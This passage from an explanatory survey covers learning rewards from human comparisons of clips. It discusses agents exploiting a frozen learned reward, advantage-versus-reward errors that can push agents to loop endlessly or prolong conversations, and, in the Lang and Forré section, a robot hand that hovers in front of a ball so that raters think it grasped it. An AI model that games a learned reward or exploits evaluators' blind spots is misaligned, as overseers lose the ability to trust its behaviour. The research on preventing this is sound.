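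These two cases may be weaker evidence about human beliefs than they appear. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the learned reward only when a finished reward model was frozen and a new agent was trained on it from scratch. This caused a large drop in performance in three games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The researchers took the frozen models from their most successful runs. Because the human experiments offered little to select from, this suggests that the models had learned from artificial choices. If so, the reward for the ladder did not reflect anyone's hope of reaching the key. The reward model may have overvalued the ladder because it learned from totals over 25 steps, which don't show which step earned the points.

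When people kept comparing clips during training, they could mark such behavior as bad once it became common. Ibarz and colleagues therefore recommend continuing to collect feedback as the agent learns.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Knox and colleagues studied a milder version of the same mistake, in which people choose by cumulative advantage but the designer assumes they choose by partial return. The reward model then learns the advantage of each action, and the agent trains on that advantage as if it were a reward.

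If the advantages are exact, this does no harm. Knox and colleagues point out that they are the same reward that potential-based shaping produces when the potential is the true value function. Since no advantage is positive, no policy can get a total reward above 0, and a policy gets 0 only if it always chooses a best action, whatever the discount factor. On the real map of the treasure example, the reward is 0 for a step right and −2 for a step left from any square but the first, so a robot that maximizes this reward walks straight to the treasure.

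This is consistent with Theorem 2 because the two results concern different kinds of reward model. For single moves from the same state, comparing advantages and comparing bootstrapped returns can lead to the same choices. A reward model that assigns rewards to states learns a value function from those choices, so an agent can collect a state's value repeatedly by staying there. A reward model that assigns rewards to actions can instead learn advantages, which don't reward the agent for waiting when it should move on.

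Learned advantages are only approximate, however, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step. The constant changes both clips' scores equally, so it doesn't affect the predicted choice. In the treasure example, adding 1.5 would make the reward 1.5 for a step right and −0.5 for a step left. The robot could then step right and left forever, gaining 1 each time around, and never finish. A constant that is too low gives the agent an incentive to end a task that it should continue.

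Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, with between 10 and 1,000 comparisons per run. One agent took the action with the highest learned advantage, while another treated the learned advantage as a reward and planned ahead. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the task should end and whether any loop had a positive total. In the other two, both agents did nearly as well as possible.

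The problem was smaller when the clips included some that continued past the end of a task, with the agent staying in its final state and earning nothing. Including these clips moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0, but not to 0. In another test, agents learned faster from learned advantages than from the true reward, as expected with a well-shaped reward.

Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake is surprisingly harmless on average, but warn designers not to rely on this, because the learned reward often contains an arbitrary bias toward or against ending the task. Marklund and colleagues summarize the same experiments more negatively, emphasizing that agents can do poorly on tasks that end. A computer generated all the choices by following the cumulative advantage model, so the experiments measure how much harm the mistake does, but not how often people's choices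 would lead to it.

Knox and colleagues also use the idea to reinterpret how chatbots such as ChatGPT were trained. Developers learned a reward from people's comparisons of replies, then trained the model to maximize it for each reply separately, even in conversations with many turns. Ignoring later turns needs a justification if the learned number is a reward, but if it is an advantage, choosing the reply with the highest number is the right policy for the whole conversation. The chatbot is then much like an agent that looks one step ahead and receives the full value of the next state.

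This argument is an interpretation of the training, which Knox and colleagues did not test on language models. It also suggests that problems might start if developers added up the same learned reward over many turns, because any error in its constant could make it look worthwhile to prolong a conversation or cut it short. To learn a reward for that purpose, Knox and colleagues would assume cumulative advantage from the outset, although they acknowledge that the known method is hard to apply to tasks this complex. This approach would also go wrong if people had mistaken beliefs, as in the treasure example.

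### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy wanted to know when a learner can recover people's goals even if their beliefs are wrong. Their answer, the Alignment Theorem, starts from two axioms about a person:

1. Some reward function $r$ expresses the person's preferences between complete, endless futures, including lotteries over such futures.
2. The person has a fixed picture of what happens after a clip, consisting of a policy $\pi$ and transition probabilities $P$. The person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the endless future that begins with the first clip and continues according to this picture.

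The person's beliefs do not have to be accurate. The theorem states that some pair $(r,V)$ explains all the person's preferences between clips by bootstrapped return, and that in any such pair, $r$ expresses the person's preferences between complete futures. A learner can therefore fit both functions to the person's choices, discard $V$, and train an agent on $r$.

To see why wrong beliefs do no damage, let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step that the person expects in the long run. The person's preferences between clips then follow the score

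$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\bar r\big)+\tilde V(s_T),$$

where $\tilde V$ is the reward the person expects after the clip, again measured relative to $\bar r$. A false belief can change both $\tilde V$ and $\bar r$. But $\bar r$ is a single constant, and subtracting the same constant from every step doesn't change which endless future is best.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, which earned a reward of 1 per step, but one of them believed the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. Each person compared random three-step clips. The learner recovered nearly the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with learned rewards ranging from 0 to 1.

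That is more than twice the number Ibarz and colleagues used for an Atari game, and here the learner had to find the rewards of only 25 squares. The researchers had made the problem harder by excluding pairs of clips that ended on the same square. When they multiplied one person's value function by 2, 4 or 8, learning slowed considerably because expectations about the future outweighed the reward within the clip. Learning was faster when they showed only pairs with the same ending, because the values then cancel. A designer could use this method without modeling beliefs, though in a complicated environment two clips may rarely end in the same state.

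The simulated people followed the bootstrapped return model exactly, so the test can't show whether real people do, which is what one would most like to check. The axioms also add assumptions. The first is a version of the reward hypothesis. Under the second, people must believe that the starting point has no effect on how often each state occurs in the long run. This rules out people who believe that a clip can have permanent consequences, such as a robot locking itself out of a building or a treatment injuring a patient for life. For them, $\bar r$ could depend on how the clip ended, so it would no longer be a harmless constant.

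The model also makes the strong assumption that a person's picture of the environment stays fixed. Someone who watches the robot bump into a wall should stop believing in the shortcut. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who are uncertain about the environment and learn from the clips they see.

These conditions play the same role as the rationality assumptions an observer needs to infer a reward from a policy. Marklund and Van Roy think choices between clips may require weaker assumptions, because a clip shows the person what happened as well as what the agent did.

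### Beliefs about what has already happened

A person can also be wrong about the clip itself. In an early experiment with human feedback, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only moved in front of the ball, but people rewarded this because the hand seemed to have grasped the ball from the camera's angle. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating such feedback as a judgment of what the person believed had happened. If the designer knows that the person thought the hand was holding the ball, the praise is evidence that the person values grasping, and the agent should not learn to hover in front of the ball.

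Their theory describes behavior by a list of features that the person cares about. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ be the true strengths of these features in a full record of behavior $\xi$, and $\epsilon(o)$ the strengths the person perceives in an observation $o$. If $R$ contains the value the person places on each feature, then

$$G(\xi)=\langle\lambda(\xi),R\rangle,\qquad G_O(o)=\langle\epsilon(o),R\rangle.$$

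The brackets denote the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by its value. The designer wants $G$, but the person's feedback reveals $G_O$. If the designer knows both $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, the feedback gives a set of equations for $R$.

One of their examples concerns a child's taste in stories. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The child's ratings of four stories are enough to determine the four values:

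| Story | Features the child perceives | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule-breaking 1, moral lessons 1 | −3 |
| 2 | Non-linear storytelling 1, moral lessons 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Scariness 1, moral lessons 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Non-linear storytelling 3, moral lessons 2 | 4 |

The second and fourth ratings together imply that non-linear storytelling is worth 2 and moral lessons are worth −1. The other two ratings then imply that rule-breaking is worth −2 and scariness is worth 1.

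Lang and Forré prove that this works for every possible behavior if its true features are a weighted combination of the features the person perceives in the observations. The person need not judge every observation correctly. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a security flaw in one program but notices the same kind of flaw in at least one other. Their rating of the other program can show how bad they consider the flaw, and the designer can apply this to the one they missed. If the reviewer never notices such a flaw, their feedback is compatible with a reward function that rewards security flaws.

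A designer will rarely know exactly what a person believes. Lang and Forré show that a different model of the person's beliefs can replace the true one, as long as it can represent every combination of goals and feedback that the true model allows and still leaves no ambiguity about the goals. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, for example by instructing it to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version that may share the evaluator's blind spots. They have not tested this experimentally, and they consider imitating human beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal.

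Lang and others studied people who see only part of what an agent does. Their method corrects for mistakes about what the agent has done, whereas bootstrapped return allows for mistakes about what will happen next. Someone evaluating an AI therapist could make both mistakes, by believing that a patient resisted a compulsion when they had not, and by expecting a minute's resistance to lead to a cure. Marklund and Van Roy suggest combining their choice model with this earlier work.
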